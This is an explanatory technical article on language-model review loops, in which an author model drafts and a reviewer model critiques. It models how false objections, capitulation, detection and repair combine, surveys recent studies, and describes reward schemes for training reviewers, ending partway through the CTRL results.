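# Training authors or training reviewers to make language-model review loops reliable

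## The review loop and the arithmetic of its errors

In a review loop, a large language model acting as the author writes a draft, a model acting as the reviewer judges it and writes a critique, and the author then revises the draft. The author and reviewer may be different models or the same model given different instructions. Developers use such loops for mathematics, programming and scientific questions, where a first attempt often contains a mistake that a second reading might catch.

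Review repairs some wrong drafts and spoils some correct ones. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) gives an example of a spoiled draft from a set of olympiad problems. The author model correctly counted 17 circles. The reviewer, which was the same model under different instructions, objected that the circles might not all be distinct, and cited the nine-point circle (a circle through nine particular points of a triangle) as a reason to expect fewer. The objection was wrong, but the author model accepted it and changed its answer to 7.

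The loop lost that answer only because the reviewer objected to a correct draft and the author gave way. A developer can therefore train authors to withstand bad critiques or train reviewers to raise fewer of them. How much either remedy could help depends on how the two failures combine, which is mostly simple arithmetic.

### Roles, rates and training methods

Papers also call the author the actor, generator, solver, executor or policy. They call the reviewer the critic, or the verifier when it gives only a verdict. A false objection is a critique that calls a correct draft wrong. Five rates describe one round of review.

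| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| a | draft accuracy | share of drafts that are correct before review |
| f | false-objection rate | share of correct drafts to which the reviewer objects |
| k | capitulation rate | share of false objections after which the author replaces a correct answer with a wrong one |
| d | detection rate | share of wrong drafts to which the reviewer objects |
| r | repair rate | share of objections to wrong drafts after which the revised answer is correct |

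The rates f and d describe the reviewer's behavior. The rates k and r describe the author's, but they also depend on the reviewer, because a critique that names the faulty step makes repair easier and a plausible false objection makes capitulation more likely. Training the reviewer can therefore change all four rates.

Other measures recur in the literature. Reviewer precision is the share of the reviewer's objections that fall on drafts that are wrong. Discrimination accuracy is how often the reviewer's verdict is correct across all drafts. Uptake is whether the author's next answer changes after a valid critique, whether or not the change succeeds. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Precise but Uncoupled*, measure detection, uptake and repair separately, because a valid warning achieves nothing if the author ignores it. A low r can mean that the author ignores valid critiques, or that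 it acts on them and fails.

Authors and reviewers are trained with the same methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further on example inputs paired with target outputs, making the target text more probable. In reinforcement learning with a correctness reward, the model produces its own outputs, a checker compares each with a known answer, and the update makes the successful outputs more probable. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several outputs for the same input and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of outputs, one better and one worse. Its best-known form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the better output relative to the worse one without training a separate model to score them.

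The natural reward for an author is the correctness of the final answer. A reviewer's reward can be based on its verdict or on the correctness or quality of the author's revision, which is called an outcome reward. Joint training updates both roles, in turn or at the same time, so that each learns from the other's current behaviour.

### Accuracy after one round

A draft is correct with probability a. It ends up wrong only if the reviewer objects (probability f) and the author then capitulates (probability k), so it survives with probability 1 − f·k. A draft is wrong with probability 1 − a, and it ends up correct only if the reviewer objects (d) and the revision succeeds (r). Adding the two routes to a correct final answer gives:

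final accuracy = a(1 − f·k) + (1 − a)·d·r

Review therefore changes accuracy by (1 − a)·d·r − a·f·k, the gain from repairs minus the loss from capitulations.

The derivation assumes that drafts which draw no objection stay unchanged. Tanveer's pipeline enforces this, and its counts are consistent with it. Of 100 drafts, 52 were correct. Self-review spoiled 3 of these and repaired 9 of the others, for a final score of 58. The formula also counts a right verdict with a wrong diagnosis as a detection, so a reviewer that rejects a faulty proof for an invented reason still raises d. The wrong diagnosis lowers r instead, because the author tries to fix a step that was already correct.

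Formatting can distort the measured rates. Scoring software must extract each final answer from free text, and it usually marks an unreadable answer wrong. If it can read the revision's answer but not the draft's, a change of format can be counted as a repair. In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) studied models that revise their own answers, separating the cases where the software could read both answers from the rest. They found that format effects outweighed genuine changes of answer in the 12 combinations of model and task where unreadable answers were common.

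In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had earlier given a coarser version of the same sum for a single model that corrects itself. Their confidence level (CL) is the probability that a correct answer is still correct after revision, and their critique score (CS) is the probability that a wrong answer becomes correct. Final accuracy is then a·CL + (1 − a)·CS. If drafts without an objection stay unchanged, CL equals 1 − f·k and CS equals d·r. Their version needs only the answers before and after revision, so it is easy to apply to almost any system. But a low CL could come from a reviewer that objects too often or from an author that gives in too easily, and the choice between training the reviewer and training the author depends on which it is.

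### A worked case

Suppose an author attempts 1,000 problems and gets 80% of them right on the first draft (a = 0.80). The reviewer objects to 20% of the correct drafts (f = 0.20) and 60% of the wrong ones (d = 0.60). The author gives in to half of the false objections (k = 0.50) and fixes 40% of the wrong drafts that the reviewer objects to (r = 0.40).

The reviewer objects to 160 of the 800 correct drafts, and 80 end up wrong. It objects to 120 of the 200 wrong drafts, and 48 end up correct. The loop finishes with 768 correct answers, 32 fewer than the author had without review. The reviewer is three times as likely to object to a wrong draft as to a correct one, but there are four times as many correct drafts, so it objects to more correct drafts than wrong ones.

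| Case | Correct drafts spoiled | Wrong drafts repaired | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 80.0% |
| Review with the rates above | 80 | 48 | 76.8% |
| Gentler reviewer: f = 0.10 | 40 | 48 | 80.8% |
| Hardened author: k = 0.25 | 40 | 48 | 80.8% |
| Gentler reviewer that misses more: f = 0.10, d = 0.45 | 40 | 36 | 79.6% |
| Hardened author that repairs less: k = 0.25, r = 0.30 | 40 | 36 | 79.6% |
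| Both remedies, no side effects | 20 | 48 | 82.8% |
| Weaker author: a = 0.30, original rates | 30 | 168 | 43.8% |

Halving f has the same effect as halving k, and either one turns a harmful loop into a slightly useful one. But a hardened author may also reject valid critiques, and a gentler reviewer may let more errors through. In the two cases with these side effects, accuracy is higher than in the original loop but below the 80% the author scores alone, so the developer would do better to drop the reviewer and save the computation. With 40 correct drafts spoiled, the loop has to repair more than 40 wrong ones to be worth running, which requires r above one third for the hardened author or d above one half for the gentler reviewer.

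Such side effects are common when developers rely on prompts alone. Yang and colleagues told Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to be confident in its answers. On average over three benchmarks, its CL rose from 90.9% to 96.2% while its CS fell from 29.3% to 14.6%. A prompt that urged criticism lowered CL and raised CS. Training reviewers can create a similar tension. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that outcome rewards alone made reviewers either too conservative or too aggressive.

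The last row of the table shows why the same reviewer can have a good reputation in one laboratory and a bad one in another. When the author is right only 30% of the time, the reviewer has few correct drafts to spoil and many wrong ones to repair, so review raises accuracy to 43.8%. With these rates, review improves accuracy when draft accuracy is below about 71% and reduces it above that point.

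Over repeated rounds, accuracy approaches the same figure. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) extends the CL and CS decomposition to many rounds and derives this limit, which in the notation used here is d·r / (d·r + f·k). In the worked case, it is 0.24 / 0.34, or 71%. The stronger author's accuracy falls from 80% to 76.8%, then 74.7%, then 73.3%, while the weaker author's rises from 30% toward the same limit. This assumes the rates stay constant from round to round, which is doubtful because the errors that survive the first round are probably harder to fix.

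### Substitutes and complements

The loss from false objections is the product a·f·k, so the more a developer has already reduced f or k, the less accuracy there is to gain from reducing the other. In the worked case, halving either rate saves 4 percentage points, and then halving the other saves only 2 more. If the author never capitulates after a false objection, false objections cause no loss of accuracy however often the reviewer raises them, although each one still requires an extra call to the author.

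The two forms of training are only partial substitutes because each can lower a different term in the gains. Training the author to resist false critiques can lower r. Each point of r lost reduces the gains by (1 − a)·d points, so the loss is largest when the reviewer detects errors well. Training the reviewer to raise fewer critiques can lower d. Each point of d lost reduces the gains by (1 − a)·r points, so the loss is largest when the author repairs errors well.

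Gains in d and r, by contrast, reinforce each other. In the worked case, raising d from 0.60 to 0.90 increases repairs from 48 to 72, and so does raising r from 0.40 to 0.60. Making both changes gives 108 repairs, a gain of 60, compared with 48 for the two separate gains added together. If either rate is close to zero, improving the other adds few repairs.

The bottleneck is detection in some systems and repair in others. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) studied debate and self-correction among models and found that between 53% and 94% of changed answers were wrong, which suggests that repair (r) is often the weak factor. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) studied a loop where the reviewer is a program that checks chemical claims against databases. When the program flagged an error, it also supplied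 the correct value, and the author repaired 80% to 97% of these errors. The loop's success therefore depended almost entirely on detection, which ranged from 19% to 94% across kinds of claim.

### Why objections lose value as drafts improve

Reviewer precision, the share of objections that are correct, follows from the same rates. The reviewer correctly objects to a fraction (1 − a)·d of all drafts and falsely objects to a fraction a·f, so precision is (1 − a)·d / [(1 − a)·d + a·f]. In the worked case, 120 of 280 objections are correct, or 43%. If the author improves to 95% accuracy and the reviewer's rates stay the same, precision drops to 14%. With an author at 30% accuracy, precision is 88%.

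An average objection yields a gain of precision × r and a loss of (1 − precision) × k, so review helps when precision exceeds k / (k + r). In the worked case, this threshold is 56%, but the reviewer's precision is only 43%. Review would help if training either halved the reviewer's f, which would raise precision to 60%, or halved the author's k, which would lower the threshold to 38%. The original shortfall grows as drafts improve. At 95% draft accuracy, the reviewer would have to cut f from 20% to about 4% just to keep its precision at 43%.

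Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, expresses the same effect as a break-even multiplier. Review raises accuracy only if the share of wrong drafts it repairs exceeds the share of correct drafts it spoils by a factor of more than a / (1 − a), where a is the draft accuracy. This factor is 3 at an accuracy of 75% and 19 at 95%. At 95%, a loop that spoils more than one correct draft in 19 lowers accuracy even if it repairs every wrong one. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, reports that a 70-billion-parameter model repaired 35% of its wrong answers on a reading test and spoiled only 5.4% of its correct ones, but still lost accuracy. In Yang and colleagues' data on self-correction in school mathematics, GPT-4 Turbo kept a larger share of its correct answers than Llama3-8B-Instruct did (96.8% against 91.7%), yet its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1% while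 Llama's rose from 71.0% to 78.1%. Even with Llama's higher repair rate, GPT-4 Turbo would have fallen just short of breaking even.

Discrimination accuracy, the share of drafts on which the reviewer gives the right verdict, hides this problem. The reviewer in the worked case scores 76%, but one that never objects would score 80%, because 80% of the drafts are correct. As the author improves, a reviewer that never objects scores higher, even though it still catches no errors.

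All these figures assume that f, d, k and r stay fixed as the author improves, but in practice they change. Reitich found that these rates depend on the whole set-up, including the task and the information supplied, and not just on the model. In one of his tests, a model solved 500 arithmetic problems with another model's worked solutions in view. When Llama 3.2 saw Mistral's solutions, 32 answers went from wrong to right and 114 from right to wrong; when Mistral saw Llama's, 263 answers improved and 10 got worse. The rate r may also fall as a rises. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) offers the hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. Calculation slips, which are easier to fix than a misconceived approach, made up 62% of GPT-3.5's mistakes but only 22% of those of the stronger DeepSeek model. The false-objection rate may also rise if the instructions push a reviewer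 to find something. In *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), a second pass over the same material raised genuine findings from 2.64 to 3.03 per item and false ones from 5.23 to 8.47.

### When an author can tell good critiques from bad

The worked case treats k and r as independent. Suppose instead that the author cannot distinguish valid objections from false ones, and that training makes it half as likely to change its answer after any objection. Then k falls from 0.50 to 0.25, but r also falls, from 0.40 to 0.20. The loop spoils 40 drafts, repairs 24 and ends at 78.4%. More training of this kind would bring accuracy closer to the author's own score of 80% but never above it. Because the training reduces losses and gains by the same factor, it can make a bad loop less harmful but cannot make it useful. The same limit applies if the reviewer instead withholds half of its objections at random,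 which gives f = 0.10, d = 0.30 and the same accuracy of 78.4%.

To get past that limit, an author has to respond differently to valid and false objections, which requires evidence that the reviewer lacks or has misread. Sometimes the evidence is already in the draft. Tanveer's reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, while the author had the full text and could check it when a reviewer complained of a missing step. More often the author has to produce new evidence, such as a derivation that does not start from the disputed draft, or the result of running the program on a test case.

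The value of a fresh derivation depends on how likely it is to repeat the original mistake. In the worked case, a draft that has drawn an objection is still correct with probability 57%. Suppose the author solves the problem again, and the second attempt gives the same answer 80% of the time when the draft is correct and 10% of the time when it is wrong. If the answers match, the probability that the draft is correct rises to 91%, and the author has good grounds to keep the answer. But if the second attempt reproduces a wrong answer 60% of the time, because the model makes the same error on every attempt, a match raises the probability only to 64%, even though the second derivation looks just as convincing to the author.

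Polat and colleagues came close to a controlled test of what outside evidence adds. Their database checker caught only 19% of errors in formation energy, the energy a compound absorbs or releases when it forms from its elements. They added a second detector, which flagged a value whenever repeated samples from the model disagreed. Detection rose to about 94% where the software could extract a value, but accuracy did not improve. For one of the models, the new detector also flagged 94% of the correct values, and since it supplied no reference value, only 46% of the flagged answers were correct after regeneration. Self-critique without tools did even worse on these energies, making 55 correct answers wrong while fixing 35 wrong ones.

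Argument is a poor replacement for evidence, and it can also lead a critic to accept an author's mistake. In *Adversarial Review* (2026), one model reviews code and a critic challenges the review. In one case, the first model wrongly approved code with a real bug and confidently rebutted the critic's challenge. The critic then agreed, and the final review no longer mentioned the bug. An author with a low k would have produced the same exchange, so an author's resistance to criticism is only as reliable as the check it is based on.

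Errors that author and reviewer share limit how reliable the loop can become. If both models hold the same misconception, the reviewer passes the wrong drafts that rest on it, which lowers d. When the misconception leads the reviewer to reject a correct draft, the author is likely to accept the objection when it rechecks the draft, which raises k. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) models the effect on detection by dividing errors into those a verifier can catch and those it can't. Repeated correction reduces only the first kind. The model assumes that the set of errors the verifier can't catch stays fixed, which the paper describes as its least realistic assumption. If 30% of the wrong drafts in the worked case contain an error that the reviewer shares, accuracy can't exceed 94%, even if the loop detects and repairs all the other wrong drafts and the reviewer raises no false objections.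 Two models can unlearn a mistake they share, but the correction has to come from a signal that neither of them produces, such as a known answer or a test result.

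## Where failures in the loop arise

Which role is worth training depends on whether a loop fails most at detection, uptake or repair. Researchers at first blamed reviewers for missing errors. In more recent measurements, much of the failure occurs later, when authors respond to valid critiques.

### The early focus on detection

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested five models on 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for tasks such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects. The models had to name the first wrong step in each solution or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, at 53% accuracy, although people without special training agreed almost perfectly with one another on four of the five tasks. When the researchers told PaLM 2 where the mistake was, its corrections improved performance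 on all five tasks. They concluded that models failed at self-correction mainly because they couldn't find their mistakes.

The same experiments gave an early sign of false objections. As the prompts required more elaborate checking, the models became much less accurate on solutions with no mistakes. Tyen and colleagues suggested that each additional check gave the models another chance to object.

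Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning* by training the author model. They fine-tuned two small models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, to critique and revise their own wrong answers. The trained models beat the originals by 14.6% on average when GPT-4 decided which drafts needed revision, but they struggled when a small model trained to judge drafts made that decision.

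These results come from models that are now several generations old. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models still had trouble locating the mistake in a wrong maths solution, even when they were also given a correct one. But d only requires the reviewer to object to a wrong draft, which is easier than naming the faulty step.

### Valid critiques that change nothing

In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang and colleagues describe a loop in which detecting errors worked fairly well but the next step failed. They ran 4,181 competition problems from the Omni-MATH benchmark through two kinds of loop, with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in every role. In the first, a pipeline, a planner broke the problem down, an executor (the author) wrote the answer, and a reviewer approved it or sent it back with a critique. In the second, three peers discussed the problem openly, shared one current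 answer, and submitted it only when all three approved. An evaluator that knew the correct answer checked each submission. If it rejected one, the loop could try again with a hint, up to three attempts in all.

| Measure | Pipeline with a reviewer | Open peer discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer precision | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Detection rate (d) | 75.4% | 87.2% |
| Uptake of valid critiques | 33.6% | 93.5% |
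| Repair rate (r) | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Correct answers kept after a false objection (1 − k) | 92.1% | 70.8% |
| Accuracy of the first submission | 72.8% | 78.6% |
| Final accuracy | 85.2% | 89.2% |

When the pipeline's reviewer objected, it was right more often than the peers were, partly because it objected less often. It missed a quarter of the wrong answers, compared with an eighth for the peers. The published counts imply that it objected to about 22% of correct answers and the peers to about 51%. Measuring only the reviewer's precision would favour the pipeline, but it would not show that two thirds of the pipeline's valid critiques left the answer unchanged.

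In one example, the task was to find the largest starting value for which a certain sequence stays bounded. The executor answered 1. The reviewer correctly pointed out that some values slightly above 1 also work and proposed a larger value, but the pipeline still submitted 1, which was wrong. The reviewer's value was very slightly too small, so adopting it would have raised uptake without repairing the answer.

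Uptake explains only part of the difference in repairs. When the answer changed after a valid critique, the new answer was correct 15% of the time in the pipeline and 31% of the time among the peers. If the pipeline had changed its answer as often as the peers did but kept its 15% success rate, it would have repaired about 14% of the errors the reviewer caught. That is nearly three times its actual rate but only half the peers' rate. Training this author only to act on critiques would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved.

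### Why ignoring critiques also protects correct answers

In the pipeline, the critique reaches the executor in a separate advice field of its prompt, and the procedure lets the executor read the advice and still repeat its earlier answer. In the peer discussion, a proposed correction can replace the shared answer, and the peers then vote on the new version. Critiques are much more likely to change the answer there, whether they are right or wrong.

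The pipeline changed its answer after 34% of valid critiques and 20% of false objections, while the peers changed theirs after 94% and 65%. The largest difference between the loops is that the peers changed their answers far more often after objections of either kind. They also distinguished valid critiques from false ones somewhat better, with a gap of 29 percentage points against the pipeline's 14. The share of correct answers that ended up wrong was 8% in the pipeline and 29% among the peers. These shares are lower than the rates of change after false objections because some of those changes were later reversed or harmless.

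Openness to critique still helped on balance here. For every 100 objections, the pipeline gained about 4 correct answers and lost 1, while the peers gained about 18 and lost 10. This advantage depends on the reviewer's precision. If both loops had equally precise reviewers and kept their own values of k and r, the pipeline would do better than the peers only at a precision below about 48%, where review lowers accuracy in both loops.

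### Changing how critiques reach the author

Yang and colleagues tested two changes to the pipeline on the full set of problems, keeping the models and the number of attempts fixed. One change required the executor to begin its reply by acknowledging what the reviewer had noted. With this change, final accuracy fell from 85.2% to 82.5%, and uptake fell from 33.6% to either 17.5% or 20.0% (the paper gives both figures). The executor could satisfy the instruction by writing the required sentence and then keeping its answer.

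The other variant placed the critique directly in the executor's working context, next to the current answer. Final accuracy rose to 86.3%, slightly above the original pipeline. The paper presents this as evidence that authors act more readily on critiques they receive directly, but the evidence is weak. Uptake, at 23% to 25%, was higher than in the acknowledgement variant but lower than in the original pipeline, and so was the repair rate, at 4.4% against 5.1%. Something other than better use of valid critiques must have raised the final accuracy. The paper suggests that the change helped the executor earlier, so that fewer wrong answers reached the stage where the metrics apply.

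More rounds of internal review also raised final accuracy to 86.3%, but the capitulation rate rose from 8% to 18%. Each round of criticism is another chance for the author to abandon a correct answer, so extra rounds can undo some of the protection that a reluctant author provides.

A smaller replication casts doubt on the idea that uptake is the key to accuracy. The researchers repeated the comparison on 835 problems with Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model from Google, in the acting roles. The pipeline's reviewer was again more precise (88% against 72%), and the peers again acted on far more of the valid critiques (74% against 9%). The peers also repaired 17% of the errors they caught, compared with under 1% in the pipeline. But this time the pipeline was more accurate, at 65.6% against 58.7%. The peers also did worse than a single model that retried after each rejection, which scored 60.5%.

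The main comparison has the same limitation, because the two loops differed in much more than how they delivered critiques. The peers also had a different approval rule, a shared history, and about 50% more generated text per problem. Most of their lead may have arisen before any review took place. Within an attempt, review added 5.8 percentage points to the pipeline's accuracy and 6.7 to the peers', a much smaller difference than the gap in repair rates would suggest. These averages are also confounded, because they include retries, which the pipeline needed more often. The study shows that an author can fail to act on a precise reviewer's critiques. It is still uncertain how much accuracy the loop would gain if the author did act on them.

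### Varying the size of each model

Another way to find the weak step is to change one model at a time. Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, did this with a loop that splits the author into two models, a generator that writes the draft and a refiner that revises it. They used six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion. In each test they varied the size of the generator, the reviewer or the refiner and kept the other two at the largest size.

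The table gives the difference between the best and worst scores as the model in each role changed size. The first four benchmarks, which cover scheduling, news summaries, logic puzzles and making programs faster, use percentage points. The last, a story-writing task, uses a rating scale, so its figures can be compared only with each other.

| Benchmark | Model family | Generator | Reviewer | Refiner |
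|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting Planning | Qwen3 | 16.0 | 9.0 | 32.0 |
| Meeting Planning | Gemma 3 | 24.0 | 8.0 | 34.0 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Qwen3 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 23.4 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Gemma 3 | 25.1 | 6.3 | 16.8 |
| ZebraLogic | Qwen3 | 8.7 | 3.9 | 13.4 |
| ZebraLogic | Gemma 3 | 27.6 | 5.8 | 17.5 |
| PIE | Qwen3 | 28.0 | 4.0 | 50.0 |
| PIE | Gemma 3 | 37.5 | 5.0 | 17.0 |
| CollaboSentGen | Qwen3 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 5.6 |
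| CollaboSentGen | Gemma 3 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 4.4 |

The reviewer's size mattered least in every row. The refiner's size mattered most in all the Qwen3 tests, but in the Gemma tests the generator's size mattered most on three of the five benchmarks.

Yang and colleagues compared a loop using the smallest Qwen3 reviewer, which has 0.6 billion parameters, with a loop in which the refiner revised the draft without any critique. The reviewer added about 10 percentage points on Meeting Planning and between 5 and 11 on the other three benchmarks scored in percentages. This comparison favors the reviewer, because a refiner revising without guidance can damage a good draft, so a developer would also want to know how the loop compares with leaving the draft alone. On Meeting Planning, the 9-point range across reviewer sizes is almost as large as the gain from adding the smallest reviewer, so the results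 are only relatively insensitive to reviewer size.

To see why size mattered so little, the researchers scored samples of critiques by hand. On the logic puzzles, 36% of the smallest reviewer's critiques were misleading, compared with 30% for a reviewer more than fifty times its size. The larger reviewer's main advantage was that it found more errors. In one scheduling example, both reviewers flagged a meeting that was 15 minutes too short, but only the larger one flagged another meeting that fell partly outside the person's free hours. The extra findings led to only modest gains, which suggests that the refiner often failed to use them.

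A weak refiner could also make the draft worse. In the main Qwen3 tests, 12 of the 30 combinations of benchmark and refiner size scored below the first draft. The researchers examined 50 cases in which the smallest refiner damaged a draft that the largest refiner, given the same critique, had handled better. The critique was misleading in only 9 of them. In the other 41, the critique was acceptable, but the small refiner changed correct parts of the draft.

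A reviewer that raised fewer false objections would have prevented few of those 41 failures. Training the author only to resist criticism wouldn't have helped much either, since the critique was usually worth following. The refiner needed to make the requested change and leave the rest alone. But the researchers selected cases where the large refiner did better, so the sample shows how small refiners fail, not how often a misleading critique makes refiners of every size fail.

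### Why size is a poor guide to the value of training

Training reviewers may still be worthwhile despite these results, because the tests compare reviewers of different sizes from the same family, with similar training recipes and the same prompt. The larger reviewer knows more and reasons better, but the comparison does not involve rewarding it for leaving correct drafts alone or for writing critiques that the author can use. Training can change those habits without making the model larger.

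Direct evidence shows that training can change a model's judgement. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained models to judge whether solutions were correct. Even small models became much more accurate at judging their own solutions, and the skill carried over to solutions by other models. Models trained only to produce solutions gained little as judges and sometimes got worse. Tyen and colleagues similarly reported in 2023 that a small classifier trained on other tasks found mistakes better than a prompted large model.

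The design of the loop in *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation* also hid part of a better reviewer's value. The refiner revised every draft, including the correct ones, under instructions to incorporate the critique, so a reviewer that recognised a correct draft could not prevent its revision. If approved drafts stayed unchanged, as in the formula for accuracy after one round, a lower false-objection rate would protect correct drafts. A weak refiner can also hide a better reviewer's value, because detecting more errors adds little when the refiner repairs few of them.

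The same caution applies to the author. A strong effect of the refiner's size shows that revising well takes some ability, but not that training can give a small model that ability. Zhang and colleagues' results are more encouraging, since their small models did learn to revise when a strong verifier chose the drafts.

### Revisions that miss the point or break something else

Stronger authors also waste valid feedback. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 recent models on tasks in coding, instruction following, medicine and other fields. A model could attempt each task several times and received feedback after each failure. Because correct attempts received no feedback, the method measures uptake and repair but not capitulation.

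The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 compare 842 revisions with the feedback that preceded them. It judged that 44% of the revisions addressed all of the feedback, 34% addressed some of it, and 22% addressed none. A second model agreed with 80% of the classifications it checked, so these percentages are approximate.

Some authors resubmitted their work unchanged. On the coding tasks, 48% of the revised attempts by Qwen3 Coder Flash were identical to the previous attempt, compared with 6% for DeepSeek V3.2 and none for Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. In one task, the tests called a function whose name the instructions didn't give, and the feedback revealed the name. Sonnet renamed its function and passed on the second attempt. Qwen submitted the same code three times. In its fourth attempt, it noted that the names didn't match but kept the old name, and it later returned to its original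 code. As in the pipeline with compulsory acknowledgement, the model stated the problem without fixing it.

Other revisions changed the wrong thing. GPT-5.2 was playing a side-job adviser, with instructions to decline unrelated questions. When a user asked whether AI had made painting irrelevant, the model answered and received feedback that it should have declined. In each later attempt it kept its argument about painting and recommended a different side job, so it failed five times for the same reason. *Precise but Uncoupled* counts any change of answer as uptake, so a revision like this would look responsive by its measure.

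Addressing all of the feedback didn't guarantee success either, because a revision could break a requirement that the previous attempt had met. In another task, GPT-5.2 reviewed a podcast against 18 ethical and safety requirements. Its first four attempts failed four, three, two and then one of them. The fifth attempt fixed the last failure but offered rewrites where the grader expected a referral to someone else, so it failed a requirement that the fourth had met. Yen and colleagues found this problem mainly in tasks with many separate requirements, and less in coding.

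The definition of r counts all of these as failed repairs, but they need different training. An author that resubmits its work without acting on valid feedback needs a reward for acting on it. If an author instead breaks what already worked, that reward alone could make the problem worse, so training also has to penalise new errors.

### Which role fails, and under which conditions

*Seq@K* also helps to separate the roles, because it compares different authors given the same kind of feedback and the same authors given different kinds. On HumanEval Pro, a programming benchmark, four models saw which tests their code had failed, with the expected and actual outputs. Without feedback, the models had similar scores over five independent attempts, between 25% and 36%. With the test results, Sonnet solved 98% of the tasks within five attempts and Qwen only 46%. Both received accurate and specific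 information, so most of that gap is due to the authors. When the models were told only that their code had failed, Sonnet still rose from 36% to 62%, while Qwen stayed at 33%. Sonnet could apparently find many of its errors without a reviewer pointing them out.

The results were nearly the opposite on a set of tasks that test reasoning with specialised knowledge. Five models received critiques from a reviewer that either could or couldn't see the grading criteria. When the reviewer could see them, the models fixed 74% of the requirements that their first attempts had failed, and each model fixed between 70% and 77%. When it couldn't, they fixed 37%, about the same as when they tried again without feedback. All five authors could act on a good critique, but without the criteria, the reviewer usually failed to supply one, largely because it lacked information. Training might teach a reviewer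 what graders tend to look for, but it can't teach it a standard that appears nowhere in the task.

A model's skill at writing drafts does little to predict which of these situations a developer will face. Across 26 model-benchmark pairs, the improvement from four more independent attempts had almost no correlation with the improvement from four attempts with feedback (−0.08, with a wide margin of error). To find out whether the author is the weak role, a developer has to give it critiques known to be valid and check how many of the errors it repairs. If it repairs most of them, the reviewer is the better target for training.

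Such a test is weak evidence about loops whose drafts are mostly correct, and so are these studies. *Seq@K* gives feedback only on failures, and *Precise but Uncoupled* used problems that its model solved only 57% of the time in a single attempt. Those conditions favour an author that accepts criticism readily. With the rates measured in *Precise but Uncoupled*, the formula for accuracy after one round implies that review would start to lower accuracy once about 69% of drafts were correct in the pipeline, and about 62% among the peers. The real thresholds are probably higher, because the rates are likely to improve on easier problems. On the two easiest levels, neither loop was less accurate than the single model that could retry.

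## Rewards for training reviewers

Most methods for training reviewers keep the author fixed, so any change in the loop's accuracy comes from the reviewer. A training step starts with a problem that has a known answer or a set of tests. The author writes a draft, the reviewer writes several critiques of it, and the author revises the draft once for each critique. A checker scores the revisions, and these scores are the rewards used to update the reviewer. The developer needs only the author's text, so the author can be a commercial model whose parameters are secret.

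Suppose the reviewer writes eight critiques of one draft and two lead to correct revisions. The average reward is 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.43. GRPO subtracts the average from each critique's reward and divides by the standard deviation, so the two successful critiques get a weight of +1.7 and the other six get −0.6. If all eight revisions succeed or all eight fail, every weight is zero and that draft contributes nothing to the reviewer's training.

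A correct revision doesn't prove that the critique helped, and comparing critiques of the same draft only partly solves this problem. An author that would have fixed its mistake anyway succeeds after all eight critiques, so none is rewarded above the others. But an author that fixes it half the time will succeed after some useless critiques and fail after others, which adds noise to the reward. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) raises the same objection to scoring only the final response. Its reward, TAISCORE, rewards a critique only if the author follows it and improves the aspect it addresses. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) tested for luck by letting the author try again without a critique, and found that critiques led to substantially larger gains than fresh attempts.

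### Passing tests as the reward

For programming, the simplest outcome reward is whether the revised program passes its tests. Xie, Chen and colleagues used this reward in a method called CTRL, described in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They started with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B as both author and reviewer, and trained only the reviewer, on 18,820 competition problems. Each critique contained an analysis, suggestions and a verdict. The reviewer never saw the tests, so it had to find errors by reading the code.

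Few critiques by the untrained model led to a successful revision, so reinforcement learning alone would have had little to reinforce. Xie and colleagues therefore first ran the draft programs and turned the results into hints. If a program was correct, the hint was to praise it briefly. If it failed every test, the hint was to ask for a fresh start, and if it failed only some, the hint included a failed test with the expected and actual outputs. The model wrote critiques using these hints, and the researchers then fine-tuned the reviewer to write the same critiques without them. In the second stage, they used GRPO, with a reward of 1 if the revised program passed all its tests and 0 otherwise.

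The table shows the results on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems.

| Reviewer | Programs that pass | Repaired (share of all problems) | Spoiled (share of all problems) | Spoiled (share of correct drafts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | – | – | – |
| Untrained | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% | 23% |
| Fine-tuned only | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% | 38% |
| CTRL | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% | 11% |
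| CTRL, three rounds | 15.15% | 8.12% | 0.85% | 11% |

The paper describes the spoiled programs as a share of the correct drafts, but its figures add up only as shares of all problems (7.88 + 4.73 − 0.85 = 11.76). The last column gives the spoiled programs as a share of correct drafts. Only 7.88% of drafts were correct, so a regression rate of 0.85% means the loop spoiled about one in nine of them.

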